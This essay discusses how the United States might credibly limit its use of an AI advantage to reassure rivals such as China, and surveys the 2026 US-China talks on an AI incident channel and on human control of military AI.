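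A limit with a fixed term might be a reasonable compromise. If it held while one country had a clear lead, others might catch up before it expired. The limit would be of little use if the lead turned out to be permanent, and a patient state could wait for it to run out.

### Why partial reassurance may be enough

Patell and Guest accept that it may be impossible to fully reassure a rival that is convinced both that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and that it wants to use it. But they think real governments are much less certain. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that the United States would abuse it. It may also expect the advantage to be temporary, in which case the limits need to last only until it can catch up.

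Suppose a rival thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70 percent chance that the United States would then get one, and a 60 percent chance that it would then trample the rival. The overall chance of being trampled is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34 percent. If the rival would lose 20 from a war and 100 from being trampled, it should attack when that chance is above 20 percent, as it is here. Now suppose that a deposit, a new law and a few years of diplomacy persuade the rival to lower its last estimate from 60 percent to 30. The overall chance falls to about 17 percent, and the rival should hold back. Together, these measures prevent a war without making trampling impossible.

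This is a good answer to the objection that imperfect commitments are useless. But it depends on the rival having realistic doubts, which some measures could reduce. For example, if the United States announced strict rules for AI-designed weapons, a nervous government might conclude that such weapons were about to arrive.

The answer also does less for countries too weak to threaten a preventive war. A promise not to threaten a country's survival would not rule out mining its harbours or taking its fishing grounds. Small countries would benefit from limits designed to reassure China only if the limits happened to cover them too. General rules, such as a requirement that Congress approve any first strike, would be the most likely to do so.

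### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have begun to talk but have accepted few limits. In 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must remain in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, little cooperation followed until Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI. At their next summit, in Washington that September, they announced what the American side calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, with the next round due by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

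The White House announcement set no date for the channel to open. According to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), it also left unclear which incidents would count and what information each side would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that both governments would first need to make their own companies report incidents, then agree on when to tell the other side. Chris McGuire, a former American official, thinks these limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows at present.

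The channel might stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not stop either from attacking on purpose. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. By 10 November Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release.

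Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both his account and that of China's state news agency, which reported Xi as saying, more generally, that the two countries should ensure that AI stays under human control. Neither account mentions inspections or a penalty. Either government would struggle to check whether an officer on the other side had made a decision or just approved a machine's proposal. Human control also wouldn't prevent an attack on a weak country, since a human could order one.

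In Patell and Guest's terms, most of this is cheap talk, meaning statements a government can make without giving anything up. They think such talk still has some value, because regular meetings let each side notice if the other's aims are changing and provide a place to negotiate something firmer. But the Americans were also trying to extend their lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) describes as a new source of friction.

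The summit also provided an example of the type shift problem. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump had about two years left in office.
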